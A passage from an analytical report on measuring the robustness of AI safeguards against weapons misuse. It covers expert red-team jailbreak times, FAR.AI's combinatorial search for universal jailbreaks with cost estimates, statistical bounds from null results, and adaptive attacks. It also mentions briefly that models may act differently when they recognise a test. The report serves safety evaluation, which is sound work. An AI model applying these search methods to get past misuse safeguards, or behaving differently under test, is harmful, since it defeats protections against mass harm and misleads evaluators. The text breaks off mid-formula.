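AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much developers invest in safeguards. It compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Investing in safeguards does less to protect open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any separate classifier.

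AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts did, so these times do not show how long a typical attacker would need. The experts use methods from earlier tests, and the seven hours exclude the time they spent learning them. In February 2026, AISI also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so human hours may measure less and less of the effort.

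### Outside testers and OpenAI's models

Developers publish some of their safeguard testing in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, the card from July 2025, gives separate results for each layer of protection against biological misuse:

- On hard prompts from red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the model's own training produced a safe result 87.9% of the time.
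- A first classifier, which picks out conversations about biology, recognised 96.0% of them.
- A second, slower monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a difficult test set.

If these rates held for the same prompts and the layers failed independently, about 2.4% of the hard prompts would produce a dangerous reply that reached the user. But an attacker looks for prompts on which all the layers fail together, and these rates don't measure how long that search would take. OpenAI also worked with 16 experienced red teamers to look for universal jailbreaks.

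AISI tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI partnership strengthens AI security through joint red teaming*, a secondary account, reports more than a dozen findings between May and August 2025. We can't calculate the time to the first jailbreak from that count without also knowing the hours worked and the date of the first success. Some findings may also have concerned only one layer of the safeguards, because OpenAI switched off certain protections during testing so that AISI could probe the others.

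OpenAI also gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of OpenAI's internal monitors. An equally skilled outsider without this access would probably have needed longer.

*ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the system card, notes that red teamers found vulnerabilities and OpenAI fixed them, so it is unclear how hard the next one is to find. After a fix, the time to the first jailbreak describes a system that no longer exists. It would be more useful to report the time to each successive jailbreak. If testers needed 5, 20 and then 80 hours, the fixes would be making flaws scarcer. If they needed about 5 hours every time, the fixes would be closing individual holes without making the system much harder to break.

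The 2026 reports on cyberattacks look more like the second pattern, though they give few exact times. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request in OpenAI's set, including tasks that take the model many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

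For the next model, GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

Six hours is still far longer than the ten minutes that Davies gave for requests outside biology on an earlier model. Developers may have extended their strongest protections to cyberattacks since then. But the two times are only loosely comparable, because the models, requests and standards of success all differed.

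### FAR.AI's search through 1,500 candidates

Hours of expert work are hard to compare because experts know different things. FAR.AI's leaderboard applies the same attacks to every model and estimates the cost, in payments to the model's provider, of finding a universal jailbreak.

Timm and colleagues began with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random and had one experienced red teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work. They spread both sets evenly over the same 23 basic approaches.

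All 1,500 candidates then went through the filter of 8, 24 and 72 requests per domain, separately for each model. Across the four models, the first stage takes 240,000 attacks, while running every candidate on every request would take 2.16 million. The first stage also loses few good candidates. If outcomes are independent, a candidate that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least 4 of the 8, the number needed to pass. A candidate that works on 10% has about a 0.5% chance.

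In July 2026, the search gave these results for the four flagship models:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These counts include every candidate that was universal in at least one of the five domains. The difference between Grok and Gemini under random search is too large to attribute to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 50 to 80 per 1,000 for Grok and 11 to 28 per 1,000 for Gemini.

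The two columns are based on different numbers of candidates, so the raw counts understate how much expertise helped. Against Grok, 6.3% of random candidates and 77% of expert-built ones were universal, a 12-fold difference. Against Gemini, the shares were 1.8% and 46%, a 26-fold difference. The expert had not tailored the candidates to any model or domain, so a determined attacker might do even better.

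Expertise mostly made attacks stronger where random search had already found weaknesses. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains by average success rate, once for each type of candidate. The two rankings were almost the same (correlation 0.93). A cheap random search may therefore be a fair guide to where a weaker model is most vulnerable, even though it greatly underestimates what an expert could do there.

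Newer models were not always safer. The experts' candidates included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. Grok 4.5 also answered 15 of the 180 technical requests without a jailbreak when the team repeated each one up to ten times. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

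### From counts to dollars

FAR.AI's headline prices come from a simple division:

average cost = money spent on the random search ÷ universal jailbreaks found

The result is about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Multiplying these figures by the counts gives totals of roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

In the technical report for FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. Neither search found a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the result when it describes a $58 attack that drew harmful information in every domain tested.

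The simple average has other weaknesses. An attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it, and a long list of successes may consist of small variations on one idea. An appendix to the technical report therefore models an attacker who works through the candidates in random order. This attacker screens each one on 8 requests, tests the survivors on 103, and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is a product of four factors:

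cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × similarity factor

**Price per attempt** is the average amount the provider charges for one request and its reply.

**Attempts per candidate** is 8 + s × (103 − 8), where s is the average chance that a candidate passes the screen. A standard sample-size calculation gives 103 attempts as about the smallest test that would wrongly accept a candidate with a true success rate of 75% at most 5% of the time, and correctly accept one with a true rate of 85% at least 80% of the time.

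**Candidates tried** is the number of candidates in the pool divided by the sum of their weights. A candidate's weight is its chance of passing both the screen and the longer test. Borderline candidates get lower weights, so one that succeeded on exactly 75% of requests has a weight of about 0.36, while one that succeeded on 90% has a weight close to 1.

**The similarity factor** raises the cost when the successful candidates share most of their techniques. It is 1 if they have nothing in common. With ten equally good candidates, it is 5.5 if every pair overlaps by half and 10 if all ten are identical.

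Suppose a pool holds 1,000 candidates whose weights add up to 40, each attempt costs 10 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, and the similarity factor is 2. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per candidate and tries 25 candidates, so the expected cost is 0.10 × 17.5 × 25 × 2, or about $88. Without the screen, each candidate would take 103 attempts, and the cost would be about $515.

The similarity factor is debatable. An attacker who tries the candidates in this pool in random order reaches the first success equally soon whether or not the successful ones resemble one another. Similarity matters more to the defender, because one repair may stop many similar jailbreaks at once. The factor therefore combines how hard it is to find a jailbreak today with how exposed the model would be after a repair.

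For the four flagship models, the formula gives these costs in dollars:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 102 | Over 14,200 | 136 | 164 | 206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 307 | Over 14,200 | 393 | 316 | 581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over 14,200 | Over 14,200 | Over 14,200 | Over 14,200 | Over 14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over 14,200 | Over 14,200 | Over 14,200 | Over 14,200 | Over 14,200 |

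The two methods rank the models in the same order but the domains in different orders. Cyberattacks are Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but by the formula they are the most expensive of the four domains in which the search found anything. A government using the leaderboard to decide which of Grok's domains needed attention first could reach opposite conclusions depending on the method.

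The entries marked "over" are censored observations in dollars. When no candidate is universal, the weights sum to nearly zero and the formula gives a very large cost. The team then sets the sum to 3, because a pool expected to contain three universal jailbreaks would still contain none about 5% of the time. The result is meant as a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak if one exists.

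There is reason to doubt that the $14,200 bound is accurate to three significant figures. It is the same for all twelve combinations of model and domain without a universal jailbreak, although the price per attempt should vary between models. It is also the same for an attacker who skips the screen, although by the formula that attacker should pay up to 13 times as much when hardly any candidates pass the screen.

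FAR.AI's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold also depends partly on mixing the two methods. Dividing $14,200 by the simple average of $58 gives 245. Using the formula for both costs gives a ratio between 69 and 139 for Grok, depending on the domain, and between 24 and 46 for Gemini. These differences are still large, and the true ones could be larger because $14,200 is only a lower bound.

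Timm and colleagues varied the formula's assumptions to see how much the results depended on them. With screens of 1 to 30 requests, the median cost across the five domains ranged from $122 to $323 for Grok and from $285 to $979 for Gemini. Grok was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini, and the other two always cost far more.

Oddly, a stricter threshold for universality lowers the estimated cost, partly because the attacker then needs fewer requests to confirm that a candidate passes. A real attacker might skip the statistical confirmation and start using a method that seemed to work. The ranking of the models is therefore much more dependable than any single cost estimate.

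### What the prices leave out

FAR.AI's prices leave out wages and apply only to an attacker who already has the tools. Someone starting from nothing would have to collect the techniques, write the software that combines them and build a grader. AISI's measure counts an expert's hours but not the model provider's charges. For a skilled attacker, the hours probably cost more than those charges. At $200 an hour, the ten minutes in AISI's first test would cost $33 and the seven hours in its second would cost $1,400.

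The other large omission is attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which Timm and colleagues left out because running them on so many candidates and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the two models with no universal jailbreaks.

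FAR.AI's bound of $14,200 for GPT-5.6 Sol applies to one way of searching for a universal jailbreak, and a skilled person may find a cheaper way. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked for cyberattacks on the model's predecessor, GPT-5.5. At $200 an hour, that is $1,200 of work, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's bound. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain, but OpenAI had updated the safeguards after AISI's test, so the two teams probably attacked different versions.

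### Counting the attacker's computation

Prices change and experts differ, so Ehghaghi and colleagues propose measuring effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. In their example, one model writes a defamatory article at the first request and another at the tenth. With ten attempts allowed, the attack success rate is 100% for both, even though the second took ten times the effort.

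The researchers estimate computation using the standard approximation that processing a text takes about 2 × N × L operations, where N is the model's parameter count and L is the text's length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They add up the operations for every model involved, including the target, any model that helps write the attack, and the grader. They then plot the share of requests that have succeeded against the average computation used per request.

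One summary of this curve is the amount of computation at which half the requests have succeeded. The other is the attack's average success rate over the whole range of computation, which is high when the attack succeeds with little computation.

The researchers applied the method to ten open models and three types of attack. Larger models were harder to break with a computation-heavy attack that uses the model's internal calculations, but size made little difference to an attack that uses ready-made templates and needs little computation. Attackers who can choose will prefer the template attack, so a model's size may add little protection in practice. Within a single model, some categories of harm took up to about five times as much computation as others. Additional safety training increased the overall computation needed to break one model but left some categories disproportionately easy.

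Very different attacks can be compared by the computation they use, which does not depend on a provider's prices or the speed of a particular chip. But the total includes the grader's computation, which can account for most of it. With a target and a grader of 8 billion parameters each, and texts of typical length for the study, one attempt with the template attack takes about 4 trillion operations to produce a reply and 32 trillion to grade it. An attacker who read the replies personally would avoid nearly 90% of the measured computation.

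The measure also treats censored results differently than FAR.AI's measure does. If an attack never succeeds on half the requests within the allowed attempts, the researchers record its cost as infinite. A lower bound would be more accurate, because they observed only that the cost exceeds what they spent.

A more serious limitation for weapons safeguards is that a different attack may succeed on each request, so the computation needed to succeed on half the requests is not the computation needed to find one universal jailbreak. Evaluators could adapt the method by adding up all the computation spent until a single attack works across a whole set of requests. Outsiders would still find it difficult to apply to the models that matter most, because calculating the operations requires the number of parameters, which developers rarely publish.

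## What a test with no successes can show

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody found one in Anthropic's 2024 bounty. Null results like these can put an upper bound on how common jailbreaks are, or how quickly people find them, but only if the test resembles the attacks that matter. Even then, they cannot prove that no jailbreak exists.

### The rule of three

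A tester can use the formula for repeated attempts in reverse. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 or more is hard to believe, because a rate that high would have produced at least one success at least 95% of the time.

More generally, let p be the unknown chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

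(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 attempts the rule gives 0.3%, and the exact bound is 0.299%. A 99% bound uses 4.6 instead of 3.

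The 95% means that if the true rate were at or above the bound, at most 5% of such tests would find no successes. It is not the probability that this system's true rate lies below the bound, because that probability also depends on what was known before the test.

### A thousand candidates out of 100 million

FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, and its random search tried 1,000 of them. None was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so by the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the share that would pass FAR.AI's test is below about 0.3% for each model. There may be no such combinations, but if 0.3% of 100 million worked, or 300,000, the search would still have had a 5% chance of missing them all.

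The same bound sounds more reassuring when expressed as effort. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker who picked them at random would need about 333 tries on average to find one. Timm and colleagues use the rule this way to turn zero successes into a minimum estimate of the effort an attack would take.

The bound assumes that the search was equally likely to pick any combination, but FAR.AI's team spread the 1,000 candidates evenly over 23 basic approaches, about 43 for each, and chose the remaining techniques at random. If some approaches allow many more combinations than others, the search undersampled them. If one approach accounted for half of all combinations, for example, its 43 or so failures would be consistent with a success rate as high as nearly 7% within that approach, or more than 3 million working combinations.

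Under the rule, zero successes among the 500 candidates that FAR.AI's expert put together would give a bound of 0.6%, but only for further candidates that the same person might build in the same way. A skilled person can also do well even when random candidates rarely succeed, as the expert's results against Grok 4.5 showed.

### Bounds from hours of work

Testers can apply the same reasoning to hours of testing. If they find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on λ of about 3 ÷ T.

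The 2024 bounty found no universal jailbreak in "over 3,000 hours", which limits the rate to at most about one per 1,000 hours. Anthropic's central estimate of the time spent, 4,720 hours, gives a tighter bound of about one per 1,600 hours. The 1,736 hours that red teamers later spent on the production classifiers give a looser bound of about one per 580 hours.

A test of 3,000 hours can easily miss a jailbreak that takes longer to find. If the true rate were one jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none would be e^(−3,000/3,700), or about 44%.

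Anthropic gave the figure of 3,700 hours for two different periods of its public demo in 2025. On 9 February, according to The Decoder (2025), Anthropic's Jan Leike gave it as the effort up to the point when someone first passed all eight levels, and said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. On 13 February, Anthropic gave the same figure for the whole demo, which by then had produced a universal jailbreak. The demo ran until 10 February, so the total had probably grown a little in between. The figure covers only the 339 people who passed at least one level. All participants together spent more than 10,000 hours.

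The chance of a null result depends heavily on which hours and which successes go into the rate.

| Rate taken from the demo | Chance of finding none in 3,000 hours | Chance of finding none in 4,720 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,850 hours (including the borderline jailbreak) | 20% | 8% |
| One per 3,700 hours | 44% | 28% |
| One per 10,000 hours (all participants) | 74% | 62% |

Even these rates are very uncertain, because a rate can't be estimated precisely from a single discovery. At 95% confidence, one success in 3,700 hours is compatible with a true rate from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours.

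The two tests also don't show that the 2025 system was weaker. If both systems yielded universal jailbreaks at the same rate, and the two tests together found exactly one, the chance that it would turn up in the demo is 3,700 ÷ (3,700 + 4,720), or 44%. The result would therefore be unsurprising if the two systems were equally strong.

The tests are not strictly comparable, because they used different classifiers, questions and grader feedback. Anthropic's estimate for 2024 also includes people who made no progress, while the 3,700-hour figure excludes them.

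The 2024 hours are an estimate. Anthropic divided the programme into blocks of time and counted a block as worked if a participant sent at least one query in it. It chose the block length that gave totals closest to the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. If those participants overstated their time by half, the true total would be about 3,150 hours, and the bound would return to roughly one per 1,000.

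A constant rate is the least realistic assumption. The four people who passed every level of the demo each spent at least 33 hours on it, so a participant was far more likely to complete a jailbreak in their fortieth hour than in their second. In 2024, 183 active participants spent a total of 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours each. A hundred people working 30 hours each may find nothing where 60 people working 50 hours each would succeed, although both groups put in 3,000 hours.

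### How far a clean result should change the odds

The rule of three identifies attack success rates that a test with no successes makes implausible, but it doesn't measure how much more confident we should be that a system is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a likelihood ratio to address that question.

Kaur compares two hypotheses. Either the system is unsafe and gives harmful replies at a rate p₁, or it is acceptable and does so at a lower rate p₀. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result from an unsafe system divided by the chance of one from an acceptable system:

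likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]^n

A reader gets their updated odds that the system is unsafe by multiplying their earlier odds by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

Suppose a model gives no harmful replies to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used public test set. This result is 0.77 times as likely if the model's harm rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%. This likelihood ratio gets closer to 1 as the harm gets rarer, because a test with no harmful replies is then likely at both rates.

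The table shows how many clean, independent prompts it takes to distinguish each harm rate from one half as high.

| Reduction in the odds that the system is unsafe | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The relevant row depends on the stakes. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the system is unsafe, it needs those odds to fall a hundredfold before approving release.

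Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a test with no successes can halve the odds only if the harm rate being tested is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for rarer harms, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any weapons category falls below this rate, because the true rates are largely unmeasured.

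Kaur also audited eight public test suites. Seven of them are large enough that a model with a harm rate of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result. None is large enough to meet that standard for a harm rate of 0.1%, which would take 2,995 prompts, because the largest suite has 2,100. AdvBench would miss a harm rate of 0.1% about 59% of the time.

Comparing two models is harder than showing that one model's rate is low. None of the eight suites has an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, which would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

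Kaur calculated the audit's results from the suites' sizes and assumed harm rates, without running any models. The smallest and largest suites do not measure resistance to jailbreaks, and making them larger would not change that. The smallest, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless prompts that test whether models refuse too much, and the largest, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes both because people cite them in support of the same kind of claim as the other suites.

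One of Kaur's headline findings is that, above a certain harm rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful reply. With 520 prompts, an unsafe model with a harm rate of 1% should give about five harmful replies, and an acceptable model with a rate of 0.5% should give two or three. One harmful reply is therefore also evidence for the acceptable rate, though weaker evidence than none. Kaur explains this in the body of the paper, but the headline finding is easy to misread without it. The finding has little bearing on weapons, where one reproducible universal jailbreak is enough to show that such a jailbreak exists.

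### Telling safe systems from unsafe ones

For weapons safeguards, the most useful part of Kaur's paper extends the formula to any kind of red teaming. Let q₁ be the chance that a test finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable system. After n independent tests without a success:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]^n

Kaur's invented examples show why the attack success rate alone is a poor guide to a test's value. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, one failure gives a ratio of 0.11. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence at the harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, one failure gives a ratio of only 0.67. If it breaks both kinds equally often, its failure provides no evidence.

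When success rates are close to 100%, however, a small difference between them can matter a great deal. A team that breaks 99% of unsafe systems and 90% of acceptable ones fails on 1% of the unsafe systems and 10% of the acceptable ones. Failure is therefore ten times as likely if the system is acceptable, which gives a ratio of 0.1.

To use the formula, testers have to define "acceptable". For current systems it can't mean unbreakable, since AISI's testers, as Davies reports, have broken every one they tried. A definition based on effort works better. Suppose an expert team needs 10 hours on average to break an unsafe system and 100 hours to break an acceptable one, with a constant chance of success in each hour:

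- If a 4-hour test finds nothing, the ratio is 0.70, which is weak evidence, because even an unsafe system would survive 67% of such tests.
- If a 40-hour test finds nothing, the ratio is 0.027, which cuts the odds about 37-fold. An acceptable system would survive 67% of these tests, and an unsafe one 1.8%.
- A 400-hour test would break 98% of acceptable systems too. A null result would be overwhelming evidence, but developers would hardly ever get one.

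### Checking Kaur's assumptions

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs. The mathematics is easy to check and, as Kaur acknowledges, follows from a 1983 medical paper on how to interpret a study in which no events occur. The formulas' assumptions are more open to dispute.

Clean results are weak evidence about rare harms, and this conclusion does not depend much on Kaur's choice to compare two similar harm rates. If an acceptable system never gave a harmful reply, the ratio for 520 prompts and a rate of 0.1% would fall only from 0.77 to 0.59. The boundary for 100,000 prompts would fall by half, to about 0.7 in 100,000.

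The limit of 100,000 prompts is more arbitrary. The first stage of FAR.AI's search used 240,000 attacks, and Hughes and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests. With a million independent prompts, the boundary would be about 1.4 in a million. Rare harms would still be hard to rule out, but the point at which ruling them out becomes impractical depends on how many prompts testers can run.

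The prompts in a benchmark are also less independent than the formula requires, because many are variations on one template. Kaur uses a standard correction for this:

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If 520 prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. The upper bound from a test with no successes then rises from about 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur warns that this adjustment is only roughly accurate when combined with formulas for rare events.

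Finally, a test with no successes applies only to the kind of prompt it used. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Since those queries came mostly from ordinary users, the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

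### Why the bounds fail against attackers who adapt

The rule of three and Kaur's formula are valid only when trials are independent. An attacker learns from each reply, so a hundred prompts from one expert amount to one trial, as Kaur points out. Anthropic recorded 198,000 attempts on its production classifiers, for which the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1 in 66,000 on the success rate. That bound would mean very little, because the attackers were refining their methods as they went.

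For the 2024 bounty, the 183 active participants are a more defensible count. The rule then gives an upper bound of 1.6%, so as many as 1 in 60 similar people might find a universal jailbreak in a similar amount of time. In the public demo, one of the 339 people who passed at least one level found a universal jailbreak. At that rate, a group of 183 people would have a 58% chance of finding none.

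Even participants are not fully independent, because they read the same papers and forums and may try the same ideas. If results across all 183 had a correlation of 0.05, Kaur's correction would treat them as equivalent to about 18 independent people, and the bound would rise to around 15%. Anthropic's survey found that participants used a wide range of techniques, which suggests they were not all repeating one another. But all except six of the 405 people Anthropic invited came through the same application process. Claude 3 Opus scored applicants for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted those with the highest scores. The test could therefore have missed attacks that people with different backgrounds or worse intentions would have tried.

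Attackers also choose their methods, whereas a random sample measures the average. If exactly one of 100 million combinations worked every time, a random test of 1,000 would miss it 99.999% of the time, and the bound of 0.3% would be correct. But an attacker who had read about that combination on a forum would succeed every time. The extreme value forecasts of Jones and colleagues estimate the worst case, but only for attackers who don't adapt.

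*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences including MetaSecAlign, which is meant to stop AI agents from obeying hostile instructions in the material they read. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on a fixed benchmark, but the rate was 96% when the researchers searched for attacks against it specifically. A larger fixed benchmark would have measured the 2% more precisely without revealing the 96%. The researchers conclude that fixed tests alone are not enough to call a defence robust.

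Adaptive testing does not fully solve the problem, because a future attacker may be more capable than the testers. But a null result from people who searched hard is better evidence than one from a fixed list of attacks, provided the testers can show they would have found a weakness if one existed.

### Making a null result more informative

Testers can show this by attacking a system with a known weakness. A developer could plant weaknesses in several copies of a system and mix them with the real one, without telling the testers which is which. The share of planted weaknesses that the testers find is an estimate of q₁. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models without safeguards, which could serve this purpose, but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

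Suppose the testers find 9 of 10 planted weaknesses and nothing in the real system. If they never report false successes, this result cuts the odds of a similar weakness in the real system tenfold (a likelihood ratio of 0.1). But ten plants are a small sample, and the true detection rate could be as low as 61%, which would cut the odds only about 2.5-fold. For these figures to hold, the planted weaknesses must also be about as hard to find as real ones. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, success on the plants will overstate what the testers can detect in the real system.

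The 2024 bounty included an accidental version of this check, the connection fault that let one report get past all ten questions. This shows that the participants could find a real flaw, but only one report fully exploited it, so they might easily have missed another flaw.

Detection rates also affect automated searches. If a search detects only a fraction d of the working jailbreaks it tries, the rule of three becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). By the earlier estimate, a perfect biology jailbreak would pass FAR.AI's test only about one time in 12, because the grader misses many successes. If that were right, 1,000 failures would put the upper bound on the share of such jailbreaks at 3.6%, or 3.6 million combinations out of 100 million. The estimate is rough and probably too pessimistic. Planting known jailbreaks in the search would allow testers to measure the detection rate instead.

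New testers make trials more independent. Kaur's standard for a new trial is a complete restart with different people and no shared notes. Bounty participants failed to break Anthropic's two-stage system, but outside experts then broke it, which shows why a second group is worth using.

Two separate teams can also estimate how many jailbreaks both have missed. If one team finds 10 narrow jailbreaks, the other finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain undiscovered. If both teams tend to try the same ideas, their lists will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low.

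A company should also fix the length of a test and the rule for ending it beforehand. If it can stop at any time, it may stop before anyone succeeds, as Anthropic could have done after five days of its demo. Reporting the hours limits this bias, because a short test gives a weak bound. The bias is worse if a company runs several tests and publishes only the best one. If each test has a 44% chance of finding nothing, the chance that at least one of three finds nothing is 83%. A company can avoid this by announcing every test in advance and adding up the hours and successes from all of them.

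Testers can also calculate in advance how much testing a claim requires. To rule out a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours with 95% confidence, they need about 11,100 hours without a success. That would cost about $220,000 at the roughly $20 an hour that the 2024 bounty paid, or $2.2 million at a professional rate of $200 an hour.

Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to do these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine developers' reports, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials. Even exact counts can be unclear. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 gave 4 failures among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five replies to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. Kaur proposes that developers state what counts as a trial, how correlated the trials are and how often the test succeeds on a known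 unsafe model.

When a developer changes its safeguards, earlier tests that found no successful attack no longer apply directly, and repeating the attack that prompted the change is not enough to replace them. After researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said that a new classifier blocked that specific exploit in over 99% of cases, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response*. That figure measures only how well the classifier blocks one known method, so testers looking for other jailbreaks have to start counting their hours again from zero.

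In software security, a repair can fail quickly. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set AI agents to attack and repair vulnerable programs in turn. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one of those 115, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found another way in. The rounds are not independent, because the same agents carried on from one to the next, and someone attacking a company's chatbot cannot normally read its safeguards. Even so, a retest of a jailbreak repair should give skilled testers time to work around it, and their hours should be counted separately from those spent on the old version.

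## From a working jailbreak to expected harm

Fixing a jailbreak prevents harm only if the fix arrives before someone has finished using it. The time available depends on how long a weapons project takes and how much of it needs the model. Perez and colleagues warn that adversaries need only one successful attack. One is enough to get past safeguards, but causing mass harm takes more.

### What must follow a successful jailbreak

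After someone finds a universal jailbreak, five more things have to happen before it contributes to an attack:

- The method reaches a person who wants to cause mass harm.
- It keeps working for as long as the project needs the model.
- The person escapes detection and account bans.
- The answers are correct and complete enough to use.
- The person has the skill, money, materials and laboratory access to act on them.

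The chance that all five conditions are met is the product of their probabilities, each calculated given that the earlier conditions have been met. If each probability were 50%, a figure invented for illustration, the product would be about 3%. But a published jailbreak can reach many people at once, and each of them is another chance for harm.

None of the five is a complete barrier. On the last, OpenAI writes that the need for physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials is still an obstacle, but not an absolute one. Jailbreaks also differ in how much harmful output they allow, and Anthropic notes that developers have no agreed scale for rating a jailbreak's severity.

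### From hours of red teaming to annual risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to put numbers on these steps. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer argues that the expected large-scale harm from its assistant, with safeguards in place, is below a chosen threshold.

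The argument concerns novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if a novice works on it for more than two weeks. In this paper, a universal jailbreak must get the model to give the same answers as one with no restrictions, which is much stricter than FAR.AI's 75% rule.

The developer starts with a red-team exercise. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each red teamer tries to get them answered. Each person's results are plotted as a curve of requests answered against hours spent. Red teamers may take the requests in any order, which makes the test cautious, because a real novice would need the answers in the order the project requires.

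Bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer measures them separately. It tells red teamers when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their recorded time for each ban. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If a red teamer worked for 20 hours and would have been banned four times, and each new account takes 5 hours, the recorded time would be 40 hours.

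Safeguard updates need a similar adjustment. The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours, but a red teamer with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole set of requests before the first update, while a real novice could use only a few answers a day. The developer therefore also updates the safeguards after every three requests that a red teamer fulfils.

The next step converts hours into risk:

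annual risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

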